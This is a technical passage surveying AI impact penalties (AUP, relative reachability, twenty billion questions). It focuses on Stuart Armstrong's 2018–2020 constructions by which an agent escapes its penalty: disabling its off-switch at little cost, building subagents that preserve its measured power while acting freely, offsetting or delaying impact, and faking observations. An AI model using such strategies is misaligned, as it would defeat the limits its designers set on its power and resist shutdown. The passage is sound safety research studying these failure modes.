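The rule that stops the agent from undoing its good work also gives it no reason to repair its mistakes. An agent that spills paint is penalized once, and the spill then becomes part of the baseline. Leaving the paint on the floor adds no further penalty, while cleaning it up may add a second one.

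The stepwise baseline can also leave harm unpenalized if doing nothing would have caused the same harm. Krakovna and colleagues point out that an agent driving on a winding road could spill coffee in the car without a penalty, because doing nothing would have crashed the car and spilled the coffee anyway.

### Catching delayed effects

Suppose an agent puts a vase on the belt and the vase breaks two steps later. Right after the action, the vase is intact, so comparing the present state with the baseline shows little damage. When the vase breaks, it is on the belt in both the real world and the baseline, so the comparison shows no difference.

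The solution is an *inaction rollout*, in which the agent uses its model of the world to predict two futures. In one, it takes the action and then does nothing for several steps. In the other, it does nothing from the start. The vase breaks only in the first future, so the penalty for putting it on the belt includes the breakage.

The Q-values in AUP include future rewards, but they are calculated as if the agent will pursue the auxiliary goal as well as possible from the next step onwards. Turner and colleagues show how this can hide a delayed effect. In their example, an agent will be shut down after two steps unless it disables its off-switch. The only auxiliary reward is 1 point for each step that it stays on. With a discount factor of 0.996, staying on forever is worth 1/(1 − 0.996) = 250 points, which the agent gets if it disables the switch at the first step. If it does nothing, its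 Q-value is calculated as if it will disable the switch at the second step, which is worth 249, so the penalty for disabling the switch at the first step is only 1. Comparing that action with actually being shut down would give a penalty of 250.

The 2019 experiments tested several versions of AUP, along with relative reachability, in grid worlds lasting at most 20 steps. All the versions below avoided pushing a crate into a corner and bumping into a person. They differed on the other three tests:

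| Version | Leaves its off-switch alone | Doesn't put the vase back | Doesn't interfere with other processes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stepwise AUP with rollouts | yes | yes | yes |
| Stepwise AUP without rollouts | no | yes | yes |
| AUP with the starting-state baseline | no | yes | no |
| AUP with the inaction baseline | yes | no | yes |
| AUP that penalizes only losses | no | yes | yes |
| Relative reachability (inaction baseline, losses only) | no | no | yes |

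Turner and colleagues expected relative reachability to pass all five tests if it used the stepwise baseline and also penalized gains. So the table is mostly evidence about those two choices and about rollouts. None of the tests involved a long plan or let the agent build another system.

The length of a rollout also matters. The AUP agents compared the two futures at a single later step, so they could miss damage that came after that step. Krakovna and colleagues instead added up the differences at every future step, giving less weight to later ones.

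### Do smaller steps cost more?

Splitting a change cannot lower a sum of absolute values, and Turner argued in 2018 that finer steps therefore could not make AUP more lenient. His argument used the 2018 version of the penalty. Take one auxiliary goal and a plan with n actions. Let V_k be how well the agent could achieve that goal if it carried out the first k actions and then did nothing until the end of the plan. The penalty for action k is |V_k − V_(k−1)|. For a two-action plan, the triangle inequality gives

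|V_2 − V_0| ≤ |V_2 − V_1| + |V_1 − V_0|

The left side is the penalty if the designer treats the whole plan as one action, and the right side is the total for two separate actions. The same holds for further divisions and for the sum over all auxiliary goals.

For example, suppose the attainable value goes from 0.50 to 0.55, then to 0.60, then back to 0.50. The plan's penalty is 0 if it is judged once, from start to finish, but 0.05 + 0.05 + 0.10 = 0.20 if it is judged step by step. If the plan had stopped at 0.60, the penalty would have been 0.10 either way. A designer who finds a step length at which the penalties are strict enough can therefore safely use shorter steps.

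This strictness can also block harmless plans, such as borrowing a tool and returning it. Some low-impact plans have a high-impact beginning, which Turner listed as an open problem.

He decided how much total impact to allow by using a device that makes one paperclip as a reference action. The agent divides its penalties by N times the impact of making that paperclip, where N is its budget. The task score never exceeds 1, so the agent won't take any action whose scaled penalty is above 1.

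The budget works only if the agent counts the penalties it has already incurred. Turner imagined a button that the agent expects to add 0.5 to its score, with a penalty of 0.1. No plan would include more than five presses, but if the presses kept failing, the agent could make a new plan after each one and keep pressing indefinitely. He therefore had the agent subtract all its past penalties from the score of any plan that involved acting again. With this change, the 2018 rule assesses each action separately but limits the total penalty over a whole period. He suggested a period of something like 100 years.

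Turner proposed starting with a very small N and raising it until the agent was useful. The later announcement reported experimental support for this approach. A colleague warned that people would be tempted to keep raising the budget, and Turner agreed but saw no better way to find a safe level automatically.

### Does the argument apply to the 2019 formula?

The argument depends on three assumptions. First, splitting a change into smaller ones must not reduce the total penalty. This holds when the penalty is the absolute value of the change or counts only losses, but not when it is the square. Second, the agent must add up the penalties for all its actions. Third, each comparison must start from the value where the previous one ended. In the 2018 version, V_1 is the end of the first comparison and the start of the second.

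The 2019 formula doesn't generally satisfy the third assumption. After the agent takes action a₁ in state s₁ and arrives in s₂, the first comparison ends at Q_R(s₁, a₁), which is calculated as if the agent's next action will be the best one for R. The second comparison starts from Q_R(s₂, ∅), which is calculated as if the agent will do nothing next. Even after adjusting for discounting and any reward received in between, the two values match only if doing nothing is one of the best next actions for R.

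The off-switch example shows that finer steps can then reduce the penalty. If each step were twice as long, doing nothing for one step would lead straight to shutdown, and disabling the switch would have a penalty of about 250. With the original steps, the agent gets a penalty of 1 for disabling the switch at the first step and 0 for doing nothing at the second, so the same behaviour has a total penalty of 1. Rollouts that all end at the same moment restore the chain, because the agent then does nothing for the rest of the period in every comparison, as in 2018.

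The scale used in the experiments causes another problem. Because it is the sum of the auxiliary values if the agent does nothing, it rises as the agent becomes more capable. Suppose there is one auxiliary reward and the agent raises its attainable value from 1 to 10. Even if the comparisons chain perfectly, the scaled penalty depends on the number of steps:

| How the agent goes from 1 to 10 | Scaled penalty, before multiplying by λ |
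|---|---|
| One jump | 9/1 = 9 |
| Nine steps of 1 | 1/1 + 1/2 + … + 1/9 ≈ 2.8 |
| Very many tiny steps | approaches ln 10 ≈ 2.3 |

Each gain lowers the penalty for the next one. For a loss from 10 to 1, splitting has the opposite effect, raising the total penalty from 0.9 to about 1.9 when the loss is taken in nine steps. So this scale reduces the total penalty for gaining power gradually, which is what a designer would most want to prevent. The 2018 version avoided the problem by using the smallest paperclip impact measured so far as its unit, which could fall but never rise. Turner and colleagues also allowed designers to scale by the penalty of some mild action, though without a similar rule that unit could rise too.

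*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) still uses the value-based scale, calling it a natural choice. It adjusts λ while the system runs, which gives a guarantee on the long-run rate of undesirable outcomes. Raising λ increases the penalties for a jump and a gradual rise in the same proportion, so it doesn't remove the advantage of splitting. It could still make the penalty large enough to deter the gradual rise, if the system recognizes the resulting outcomes as undesirable.

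The optimization inside the Q-values can also lead an agent to plan one thing and later prefer another. Armstrong (2020), in *Why is the impact penalty time-inconsistent?*, attributed this inconsistency to the penalty optimizing over the agent's own possible policies, rather than to the baseline resetting at every step. Turner had proved in 2018 that an agent's evaluation of a plan would stay consistent, but the proof assumed that the paperclip unit remained constant.

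### Planning around the penalty

Even when finer steps can't reduce the total penalty, an agent can look for actions that reduce the measured impact of other actions. Turner listed several ways to do this in 2018.

One way around the penalty is for the agent to arrange in advance for its impact to be offset. Suppose it builds a machine that takes the vase off the belt, waits for the agent to receive its reward, and then puts the vase back. A rollout that starts when the agent presses the machine's button ends with a broken vase, as it would if the agent had done nothing. The agent never has to undo anything itself, so the rule against cancelling past penalties doesn't apply. Turner's version of the problem also covers human reactions. If a plan would make people respond drastically, the agent could first arrange things so that they respond less.

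The agent could also delay its impact until after the budget period, or after the period over which the penalty measures attainable values. A device that starts working in year 101 might incur little penalty under a 100-year budget. Turner acknowledged that the penalty captures less and less long-term impact as the end of the period approaches, and he had no complete solution. Making the period longer postpones the problem, and always extending it 100 years from the present seemed to make the agent's preferences inconsistent over time.

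He also mentioned devices that feed the agent false observations, so that its auxiliary goals seem as attainable as before while it pursues its real goal without restraint.

### Intent verification

Turner's remedy was to check what each action is for. In an ordinary plan, he reasoned, every action helps the agent towards its goal, since otherwise it would do better to do nothing. Building a machine to hide the agent's impact doesn't help it make paperclips, so an agent that cared only about paperclips wouldn't bother. His test, *intent verification*, works as follows:

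1. For each possible action, calculate how well the agent could achieve its main goal by the end of the period if it took that action and then ignored the impact penalty.
2. Calculate the same thing for doing nothing at this step.
3. If the action doesn't give a strictly higher value, add a penalty of 1.01.

Since no plan can score more than 1, the extra penalty rules the action out. The test assumes that actions are small. An action as large as "go to the store and buy food" could pass even if it included some offsetting. For large actions, Turner suggested allowing the agent only to do nothing or take the best action for its main goal. The agent would then follow the unrestrained plan until the impact penalty became too high.

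Stuart Armstrong objected that the test did not separate real restraint from evasion. He had proposed a subagent that would get around the penalty, a construction he developed further over the next two years, and he asked how Turner would distinguish an agent that used it from one that really kept its impact low. He argued that any plan short of the optimum contains steps that set back the agent's goal if one looks closely enough, so a test that forbids such steps also forbids restraint. An agent that makes only one paperclip must at some point allocate less energy than it could have, and a coffee-making agent that takes care not to crush a baby makes less coffee as a result.

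Turner answered that an action only has to be better than doing nothing, not the best available, just as making one paperclip is better than making none. He added that avoiding the baby could also help the agent make coffee, because people might shut it off if it crushed the baby. Armstrong replied that avoiding the baby would then be the optimal action, so it wasn't an example of restraint. Turner expected that gentle plans made up entirely of helpful steps would usually exist, but he said it was an open question how far this held.

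Armstrong's example was a machine that asks how many paperclips to make. The agent enters 1, then confirms when the machine asks whether it is sure it doesn't want any more. Confirming is clearly a bad move for an agent that wants paperclips. Armstrong contrasted this with an exchange in which the machine offers to help the agent avoid its impact penalty. He admitted the examples were a bit silly, but thought they showed why the test couldn't distinguish evasion from other suboptimal plans.

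The test still seems to fail here when the action is compared with doing nothing. If the agent does nothing, the machine's question stays on the screen and the agent can still order a million paperclips at the next step. Confirming the order for one paperclip leaves the agent no better placed to make a million, and possibly worse. The test would therefore add 1.01 to the penalty for confirming, even though any designer would want the agent to confirm.

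Another commenter found a similar problem with timing. In a completely predictable world, an agent that can carry out its plan at any time gains nothing by starting now, so every early action fails the test. The agent would wait until the last moment the plan could still succeed. Turner agreed, but didn't expect such situations to be common. He had already said that the test might be too strict, and that he preferred a test that was too strict to one that was too lenient.

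Small steps therefore help the 2018 proposal's impact penalty, since they can only raise it, but they hurt its intent test. They expose more of the moments when a restrained agent holds back, which the test wrongly flags as evasion. The 2019 formula has no intent test, so an agent can take a step solely to lower its later penalties.

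## How a subagent cancels an impact penalty, 2018 to 2020

An agent might build a second agent solely to lower its own later penalties. Stuart Armstrong explored this strategy between 2018 and 2020, first against Turner's original version of AUP and then against the 2019 formula. He showed that the presence of a suitably programmed subagent need not change any of the values that AUP measures. He also argued, less conclusively, that an agent could build the subagent without incurring much of a penalty.

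### The construction of 2018

In Turner's 2018 version, the auxiliary goals were all the goals that a computer program could score, with less weight given to those that needed longer programs. Each goal was scored only on the actions the agent had taken and the observations it had received. A subagent that controlled those observations could therefore transform the world while the agent's measured abilities stayed the same.

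Armstrong gave the agent two special first actions. One, a_null, does nothing. The other, a_sub, creates a subagent that maximizes the agent's main goal but keeps the agent's later observations at the same probabilities they would have had without the subagent.

To compare the two penalties, take any auxiliary goal u and define a twin that swaps the two actions. The twin scores a record beginning with a_sub as u would score the same record beginning with a_null, and the other way round. The later observations are equally likely after either action, so whatever u adds to the penalty for a_sub, its twin adds to the penalty for a_null. The twin takes about as many bits to write down as u, so it has about the same weight. Summing over all goals gives

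Penalty(a_sub) ≈ Penalty(a_null)

The match is rough because describing the swap takes extra bits, and each extra bit halves a goal's weight. But the penalty for a_sub doesn't grow with the damage the subagent does.

Armstrong admitted to a slight cheat. If the agent's main goal also depends only on its observations, and those stay the same, the agent gains nothing from the subagent's work. The main goal has to be something like the agent's best guess about how many paperclips exist, which rises as soon as the agent knows what the subagent will do. A designer could choose auxiliary goals of the same kind, and their values would then reflect the subagent's work. However, this would make AUP closely resemble Armstrong's earlier proposal, *twenty billion questions*, which penalizes changes in a long list of chosen facts about the world. Turner had wanted a measure that needed no such list.

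Turner already knew of the scheme because Daniel Demski had suggested it to him at MIRI that summer. Turner relied on intent verification to rule it out.

### A grid with two buttons

Armstrong's illustrated 2020 post uses a grid small enough for a reader to check every penalty by hand. The agent moves one square per turn and can handle objects in the eight squares around it. Three pieces of a second robot lie to its west. The main reward, R₀, is 1 point the first time any robot moves onto a blue button in the east.

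The only auxiliary reward, R, is 1 point the first time any robot moves onto a red button. Pressing the button is not the agent's goal, but its penalty depends on how soon it could do so. The agent starts 8 turns away, so with a discount factor γ its attainable value under R is γ⁸, or 0.43 if γ is 0.9.

The direct route to the blue button takes 9 turns and passes right next to the red one. By the seventh step, the agent's attainable value has risen from γ⁸ to γ, and the penalties along the way add up to 0.9 − 0.43 = 0.47, multiplied by whatever weight the designer has chosen. With a large enough weight, the agent won't walk that way. Building a second robot costs it nothing:

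| What the agent does | Attainable R afterwards | Attainable R if it does nothing instead | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes a step towards the red button | 0.48 | 0.43 | 0.05 |
| Assembles the second robot's body, without legs | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0 |
| Programs it | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0 |
| Attaches the legs and switches it on | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0 |
| Does nothing while the subagent acts | any value | the same value | 0 |

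During assembly, the agent's best way to pursue R is still to walk to the red button, and building the robot doesn't change the length of that walk. Armstrong checked the awkward case in which the button is right beside the half-built robot. Using the robot would be no faster, because the agent would need at least one turn to finish it and the robot would need another to step onto the button, while the agent could get there itself in two.

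The program makes the subagent do nothing for its first two turns and then do whatever the agent wants. This delay keeps the penalty at zero when the agent switches the subagent on. If the agent headed for the red button at that point, the subagent could neither press the button first nor get in the way, because it moves at the same speed and starts two turns late.

From then on, the agent does nothing, so the stepwise penalty stays at zero. After two turns, the subagent can take the direct route to the blue button or do anything else.

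In an earlier example, Armstrong showed how much power an agent could unleash in this way. A long corridor has alcoves along one side, and any robot that enters one can teleport anywhere from then on. The designer wants the penalty to keep robots from teleporting. The red button is reachable only by teleporting, so the penalty depends on the distance to the nearest alcove. If R is large enough, an agent on its own zigzags down the corridor, always staying two moves from an alcove. But the penalty leads an agent with spare parts to stay where it is and build a subagent, which walks into an alcove and teleports to the blue button. Armstrong found this worthwhile whenever the agent's walk would take three turns longer than building the subagent.

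### The general derivation

The 2019 formula penalizes building a subagent by the absolute difference between Q_R(s, build) and Q_R(s, ∅), summed over the auxiliary rewards R. To calculate Q_R(s, build), one assumes that the agent builds the subagent and then does whatever is best for R. The agent never intends to do that, so it can program the subagent to behave one way in this imaginary case and another way in reality. Armstrong assumed the following:

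- The agent builds the subagent in a single action.
- The subagent can see which policy the agent is following.
- The subagent can dismantle itself, which leaves the agent as well placed as if it had built nothing.
- The subagent has a plan for the main goal that produces no more of any auxiliary reward R than the agent could get by doing nothing this turn and then maximizing R itself.

The agent gives the subagent a rule for its first turn. If the agent has started maximizing some auxiliary reward R, the subagent dismantles itself. Otherwise, the subagent pursues the main goal.

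Suppose the agent builds the subagent and then turns to maximizing R. The subagent sees this and dismantles itself, and the agent is left where it would have been if it had done nothing. So

Q_R(s, build) = Q_R(s, ∅)

for every R, and the whole penalty is zero.

The assumption about the subagent's plan is needed because the agent could also pursue R by leaving the subagent alone. Suppose R counts solar panels and the agent could put up 40 by itself. If the subagent would put up 30 while making paperclips, the agent does better under R by taking over, so Q_R stays at 40. If the subagent would put up 60, the best policy for R is to let it continue, so Q_R rises to 60 and the penalty for building the subagent is 20. Armstrong thought harmless plans of this kind very likely existed, and that the challenge was to find one that also did well on the main goal.

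The rule binds the subagent for only one turn. After that, the agent does nothing forever and incurs no penalty, while the subagent pursues R₀ without restriction. Armstrong's *Stepwise inaction and non-indexical impact measures* extends this part of the argument to every impact measure that uses the stepwise baseline. The penalty disappears completely only in a world without chance events; otherwise, it becomes partly a measure of randomness.

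Some of the assumptions can be weaker. The subagent doesn't have to dismantle itself if it can help or hinder the agent by the right amount. Suppose the agent could get 0.43 of an auxiliary reward R alone, 0.60 with the subagent's full help and 0.10 if the subagent obstructed it. A subagent that would help with probability 0.66 and obstruct otherwise keeps the agent's average at 0.43. The subagent can see which R the agent is pursuing, so it has to get the balance right for only one auxiliary reward at a time.

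Requiring the subagent to see the agent's policy is stranger. A commenter objected that the standard mathematics keeps an agent's mind separate from its environment, so it cannot represent a subagent that reads the agent's mind. The definition also looked circular, since the best policy for R depends on how the subagent will respond, and the subagent's response depends on whether the agent is following that policy. Armstrong replied that the subagent only needs to see the agent's behaviour. In the grid, it only has to get out of the way if the agent starts moving. Walking to the red button is then the best policy for R, and the subagent can tell that an agent standing still is not following it.

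Armstrong assumed that building a subagent takes a single action so that he could separate the effect of having a subagent from the effect of making one. The analysis is much harder without this assumption.

### Whether rollouts catch the subagent

Rollouts are meant to catch delayed effects, such as those of a subagent that waits two turns before acting. Whether they do depends on what the agent does in the predicted futures.

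Suppose the designer uses a routine policy in the rollouts, such as patrolling a building. The agent patrols in both futures, with and without the subagent, and the penalty compares how well it could then achieve R. The agent can program the subagent to keep this ability unchanged for as long as the agent patrols, and to act freely as soon as the agent does anything else. The two futures then match, so the penalty for building the subagent is zero. In reality, the agent stands still, and the subagent starts acting freely on the first turn when a patrolling agent would have moved.

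If the patrol begins with a turn of standing still, the agent can signal with some other nearly harmless action. Without an early signal, the subagent might not know which auxiliary reward the agent would pursue after the patrol, so it would have to stay ready for all of them.

Taking the absolute value of the difference at each step of the rollout, rather than after adding the differences up, makes the penalty stricter but doesn't help much. Suppose the subagent would raise the agent's attainable value by 0.1 at one step and lower it by 0.1 at the next. Added up first, the differences cancel. Under the stricter formula they total 0.2, ignoring discounting. The subagent therefore has to match the baseline at every step, but only while the agent patrols, which the agent won't do.

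Rollouts in which the agent does nothing constrain the subagent. After building the subagent, the agent really does nothing, so the rollout predicts what will actually happen. The subagent cannot behave well in the rollout and differently in reality, because it cannot tell them apart. Rolling out the agent's actual policy has the same effect. Krakovna's and Turner's teams proposed do-nothing rollouts, so patrol-style rollouts are mainly a risk if a designer generalizes the idea.

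The subagent is still less constrained than the agent. In the discussion below *Stepwise inaction and non-indexical impact measures*, Armstrong applied inaction rollouts to the teleporter example. Neither the agent nor the subagent can press the red button, but only the subagent can gain the ability to teleport, because the penalty depends on what the agent could do. In effect, the rule becomes an inaction baseline that starts when the agent builds the subagent.

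A commenter there suggested choosing auxiliary rewards that any active subagent would trigger, such as a reward for reaching any state other than the one before the subagent existed. If nothing else in the world changes, only a rollout with the subagent leaves that state. The designer wouldn't have to define what a subagent is. Armstrong answered that the resulting penalty would also have to be larger than the penalty for doing the task in other ways. Ordinary work changes the state of the world too, so it would trigger the same reward.

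The commenter agreed that this comparison mattered and gave a reason why building a subagent might incur a smaller penalty. On a winding road, a stepwise baseline with rollouts can penalize a driving agent every time it turns the wheel to avoid a crash. An agent that builds a robot driver and then does nothing avoids these repeated penalties.

### The cost of building

The derivation compares a world that contains a finished subagent with one that does not. A capable subagent would take many actions to build, and AUP penalizes each of them. Armstrong said that this step was where his argument was most open to criticism. He had examples in which the agent could build the subagent without penalty, and he argued that a superintelligent agent should manage this in most situations because nobody had proved it impossible. The lack of such a proof is weak support for his claim. With many auxiliary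 rewards, the agent has to hold many values steady through every stage of the work, and an example with a three-piece robot in a grid is little evidence of how hard that would be.

The penalty is likely to be largest when the agent has a nearly finished robot that it can still reprogram. Suppose the agent could get 0.43 of R by itself, but 0.80 by finishing the robot and sending it to the red button. Reaching that stage raises the attainable value by 0.37, even if the agent intends to use the robot for something else. Armstrong's solution was to design the subagent's policy first, make it hard to change, and build the body around it. In the grid, the agent therefore programs the robot before attaching its legs.

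Building the subagent can also reduce what the agent can do, by using up resources or leaving an obstacle in its path. Armstrong suggested that the finished subagent could compensate by helping with R. But this help counts during the early stages only if finishing the subagent is the best way to pursue R. Otherwise, Q_R is calculated as if the agent abandons the project, so it reflects the full loss of resources.

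Armstrong later described a schedule by which an agent could build a subagent without penalty under a 2020 variant of AUP, where the only auxiliary reward is the agent's main reward. A commenter called Ofer had first raised the problem. Suppose a subagent takes 10 turns to build and needs 5 more to do its job. The agent programs it to waste one turn if it is ready on time, and so finish on turn 16. If the agent pauses once while building it, the subagent is ready on turn 11, starts immediately and also finishes on turn 16. At each stage, continuing and pausing for a turn have the same result, so the penalty for continuing is zero. The schedule assumes that building the subagent is already close to the best way to maximize the main reward.

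An agent can gain from building a subagent even if the penalty isn't zero. Suppose 100 building steps each carry a penalty of 0.01, for a total of 1, and the finished subagent earns 0.05 points per turn. Ignoring discounting, the agent makes up the penalty in 20 turns and gains from then on. A limit on the total penalty wouldn't necessarily prevent this, because the subagent's later work adds nothing to the total. The building penalty protects the designer only if it is large compared with everything the subagent will ever earn, or if it exceeds the agent's limit on total penalty.

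Flo, who summarized Armstrong's argument for the Alignment Newsletter, wasn't sure that the subagent would be as free as Armstrong claimed. It might be tightly restricted if it had to keep balancing the agent's attainable values. For example, the subagent might offset a gain by weakening the agent, but the agent would incur a large penalty for building something that was going to weaken it, unless it could reverse the damage.

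Armstrong replied that the subagent needs no separate commitment. It can have the same goal as the agent, the main reward minus the penalty, where the penalty still refers to the original agent. The subagent can then become powerful and adjust the agent's abilities only as necessary. He later added that the subagent need not be constrained at all after its first action. This answers Flo's doubt for the plain stepwise baseline. With inaction rollouts, the subagent has to keep the agent's attainable values steady throughout the rollouts, and its remaining freedom depends on the auxiliary rewards.

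Flo also pointed out that an agent's ability to achieve R may depend mostly on which subagents it could build. A specialist that pursues only R might be easier to make than a powerful general agent. An agent that spent its time and materials on the general agent could then be less able to achieve each auxiliary reward, and would incur a large penalty. Self-dismantling solves this only if it recovers the time as well as the materials. Otherwise, the subagent has to serve each R as well as the specialist would have. Armstrong agreed that most subagents would have an impact, but thought the question was whether the agent was clever enough to build one that didn't.

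Turner noted that Armstrong's example implicitly gives the agent extra abilities, since it can make requests of the subagent and install any program in it, including one that responds to the agent's past actions. He still accepted that the loophole was real, and said the main open problem in impact measurement was that an agent could make the formal measure of its power no longer match its real power.

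## Which impact measures withstand subagents, 2020 to 2023

Under the stepwise baseline, an agent can escape its penalty by building a subagent and then doing nothing. This doesn't work under the inaction baseline, which always compares against a world where the agent never acted and so never built the subagent. In 2020 Armstrong found that what a subagent can still do under the inaction baseline depends mainly on whether the penalty keeps the agent from gaining abilities or from losing them.

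### A rule against gaining power

In the grid with the two buttons, an agent that had never acted would still be 8 moves from the red button, so the baseline value of the auxiliary reward R is always γ⁸, or 0.43 if γ is 0.9. If the penalty at each step is the amount by which the agent's attainable R exceeds 0.43, the agent has to stay at least 8 moves from the red button to avoid any penalty, so it must take a long, winding corridor to the blue one.

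A subagent can take the short corridor. When the subagent is one move from the red button, the agent is still 8 turns away, so the agent's attainable R is still 0.43 and the penalty is zero. If the agent itself stood on that square, its attainable R would be 0.9 and the penalty 0.47. If the agent can build the subagent without a penalty, it gains by doing so whenever building it takes fewer turns than the detour adds.

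In another version of the grid, Armstrong removed a one-way door, which brought part of the long corridor within 8 moves of the red button. The agent then incurs a penalty on either route. Sending a subagent avoids that penalty, so it can be the best plan even if building the subagent carries some penalty.

The trick fails if the agent can give the subagent orders. Suppose the subagent is just north of the red button and would obey a shout of "go south!" The agent could then get the button pressed in one turn, so its attainable R would be 0.9. Anything the agent can order the subagent to do counts as something the agent can do, so an obedient subagent would have to take the long corridor too. To evade the penalty, the agent has to program the subagent and then give up control of it, which is a small sacrifice if the subagent has the same goal.

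The penalty can constrain even an independent subagent. Suppose the red button lies across the short corridor, so that any robot going that way has to step on it. R gives reward when *any* robot presses the button, so as the subagent approaches, the agent could get R just by waiting. Its attainable R rises to 0.9, and the penalty rises with it. If the penalty is strict, the subagent has to go the long way round, although, unlike the agent, it can still pass close to the red button.

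The rule "do not be able to press the red button" has become "do not press the red button". Armstrong also tried a more unusual reward, R, which pays out only if a robot stays on the button for an odd number of turns. A subagent can cross the button and pause for one extra turn, so that R never pays out. The agent can't avoid the penalty this way itself, because AUP calculates its attainable R as if it will do whatever is best for R. That rules out the extra turn, so the penalty rises as the agent approaches the button.

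The weaker rule's effectiveness depends on the auxiliary rewards. If designers choose rewards that respond to almost any large-scale activity, a ban on changing them will restrain the subagent considerably. But random rewards, like those Turner's team used, may hardly change while a subagent gathers resources. Armstrong thought a subagent could become very powerful this way and then take complete control of the rewards.

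### A rule against losing power

Armstrong tested a penalty equal to the amount by which the agent's attainable R falls below the baseline. The grid has only one set of legs, so if the agent gives them to a subagent, the agent can no longer walk to the red button.

An independent subagent can't make up for this. If it doesn't reach the red button as soon as the agent could have, the agent's attainable R falls below the baseline. If it does reach the button in time, R gives its reward, but the button works only once, so attainable R is zero from then on and the penalties accumulate.

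An obedient subagent does make up for it, because the agent could order the subagent onto the red button at any time, which keeps attainable R high. The agent can then send the subagent past the red button to the blue one. This doesn't defeat the rule, because the agent and the subagent together can still press the red button.

AUP penalizes gains and losses alike, so a subagent has to keep the agent's attainable R exactly at the baseline. Armstrong compared this to keeping very little cash on hand while carrying a bank card. If the agent could have reached the red button in k turns and gives away its only legs, it can program the subagent to stay within k squares of the button and to take exactly k turns to reach it if ordered there. Attainable R is then always γᵏ, the same as in the baseline, even though the subagent could reach the button sooner.

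### Why the direction matters

Armstrong's general argument compares two quantities. Write V′ for the baseline value of R.

- P_A is the most R the agent could get, given how it has programmed the subagent to respond, minus V′.
- P_pair is the most R the two could get if both were trying to maximize it, minus V′.

The pair can do anything the agent can do with the subagent's fixed responses, so P_pair ≥ P_A. When the subagent stands next to the red button and does not follow orders, P_A is 0 and P_pair is 0.47.

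A designer would like to penalize the pair, but the formula contains only P_A. A penalty on losses gets smaller as power rises, so the agent's penalty is at least as large as the pair's would be. Keeping the agent's penalty low therefore keeps the pair's low too. A penalty on gains gets larger as power rises, so the agent's penalty can be zero however powerful the pair becomes. The only remaining guarantee is about what happens in practice:

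R that the two actually obtain − V′ ≤ P_A

If P_A is zero, the pair never obtains more R than the baseline value, but it may be able to obtain far more.

Outside the grid, Armstrong suggested that the subagent could first cripple the agent, with the agent's help, until the agent could only do nothing or ask for more of one auxiliary reward. In the extreme case, the subagent would lock the agent inside itself. If the subagent would grant each request up to the baseline value and no further, every attainable value would match its baseline. The agent would never make a request, and the subagent could do anything that didn't raise an auxiliary reward above the baseline.

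Armstrong admitted that these are a lot of constraints to satisfy at once, but a capable agent would have far more actions to choose from than a robot in a grid.

### Measuring the world instead of the agent

AUP is an *indexical* measure, meaning that it depends on what this particular agent could do. Armstrong's twenty billion questions depends instead on a list of facts about the world, which Naiff and Goel suggest could include the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing price of the Shanghai stock exchange. A change in that price affects the measure in the same way whether the agent or a subagent causes it. *Stepwise inaction and non-indexical impact measures* concludes that under the inaction baseline, a subagent makes no difference to non-indexical measures.

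Armstrong collected his results in a set of summary tables, *Subagents and impact measures*. Combined, they give the following:

| Measure | What it penalizes | Can the agent build a subagent without a penalty? | Does the subagent neutralize the penalty under the stepwise baseline? | Under the inaction baseline? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twenty billion questions | changes in listed facts | yes | yes | no |
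| Relative reachability | lost options | yes | yes | no |
| AUP | gains and losses in ability | probably | yes | mostly |

Krakovna had urged Armstrong to separate the effect of the baseline from that of the measure. She correctly suspected that twenty billion questions would fail under the stepwise baseline, but she also expected AUP to be safe under the inaction baseline, and it mostly isn't.

Relative reachability is indexical too, since it counts the states that this agent could reach. It withstands subagents because it penalizes only losses of reachability. A commenter on the tables noted that AUP and relative reachability formally share a flaw, because an agent and its subagent together can have more power than either formula measures. The flaw matters in practice for AUP because AUP is supposed to keep power low, whereas relative reachability is supposed to preserve it.

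The drawback of relative reachability is that it doesn't limit how much power an agent can gain. Naiff and Goel argue that this eventually undermines the measure even without a subagent, because a powerful enough agent can do drastic things without losing the ability to reach its old goals. For example, an agent with an advanced enough factory could demolish a town with little penalty if it could quickly rebuild it exactly.

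The "twenty billion questions" approach requires someone to write the list of questions. Armstrong showed why a neutral physical description is inadequate. Suppose an AI calculates that its actions have very slightly unbalanced the Earth, and that this will noticeably shift the orbits of the planets within a billion years. Killing every human would be trivial in comparison if impact were measured by mass displaced. So designers have to choose variables that reflect what people care about, which brings back some of the difficulty they hoped to avoid by limiting impact.

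They also have to decide how to combine the variables. One option that Naiff and Goel give is the expected size of the largest single deviation:

E[ max over i of |φᵢ(s) − φᵢ(s′)| ]

Here φᵢ is the i-th variable, s the current state and s′ the baseline. Under this formula, moving every variable by one unit incurs the same penalty as moving just one, so an agent could make many moderate changes and be penalized for only one. Summing the deviations would prevent this, but billions of harmless small changes could then add up to a prohibitive penalty.

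Both measures withstand subagents only when they use the inaction baseline, which gives the agent a reason to undo the good it has done. Naiff and Goel don't think this is always bad. For example, a robot that opens a door to fetch groceries should close it again. Reversing a change made long ago is more dangerous, because people may have made decisions that depend on it. Naiff and Goel suggest a compromise in which the agent chooses a policy for a fixed period and compares the result with doing nothing for the whole period. This limits impact over the whole period instead of for each decision, so a measure based on a list of world variables would count whatever a subagent did in that time. The agent could still offset its work within the period, or delay its impact until afterwards.

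### The rolling boulder

To fix the formula by including the subagent and penalizing P_pair directly, the designer would have to define in advance what counts as a subagent, and the definition would have to cover anything the agent might build. P_pair also depends on what the subagent could have done differently, but a subagent doesn't need to have choices.

In Armstrong's example, the agent sets a boulder rolling towards the blue button. It makes no sense to ask what would happen if the boulder "decided" to go south as it passed the red button, because its momentum makes that impossible. A subagent with a fixed program that takes it straight past the red button can't go south either. The laws of physics determine both paths, so it is hard to say why the formula should include imaginary choices for the subagent but not for the boulder.

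A commenter considered measuring how well anyone could achieve R, without referring to the agent. But the agent would then have an incentive to keep people from becoming too good at achieving R. Turner replied that this would stop people from actually optimizing R if the agent could observe the whole state of the world, but that the idea seemed decent if the agent could observe only part of it.

The same commenter asked who is responsible if Alice and Bob's son Carl breaks a vase. The answer depends on Carl's age, among other things, and people have developed complicated rules for such cases. He expected a robust impact measure to need similar detail about its environment. Turner disagreed, calling responsibility a red herring, and said that simple measures had already scaled well to complex environments. Those environments tested for side effects, however, whereas the dispute was about agents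 that could build other agents.

Naiff and Goel add that an agent might persuade a human to do its work instead of building anything. A formula that covered this would have to distinguish a person acting on the agent's behalf from one who merely took its advice.

### Evading the penalty without a subagent

Armstrong concluded that subagents are only the clearest example of a more general problem. The penalty depends on what the agent could do in the future, so the agent can reduce it by restricting its own future actions.

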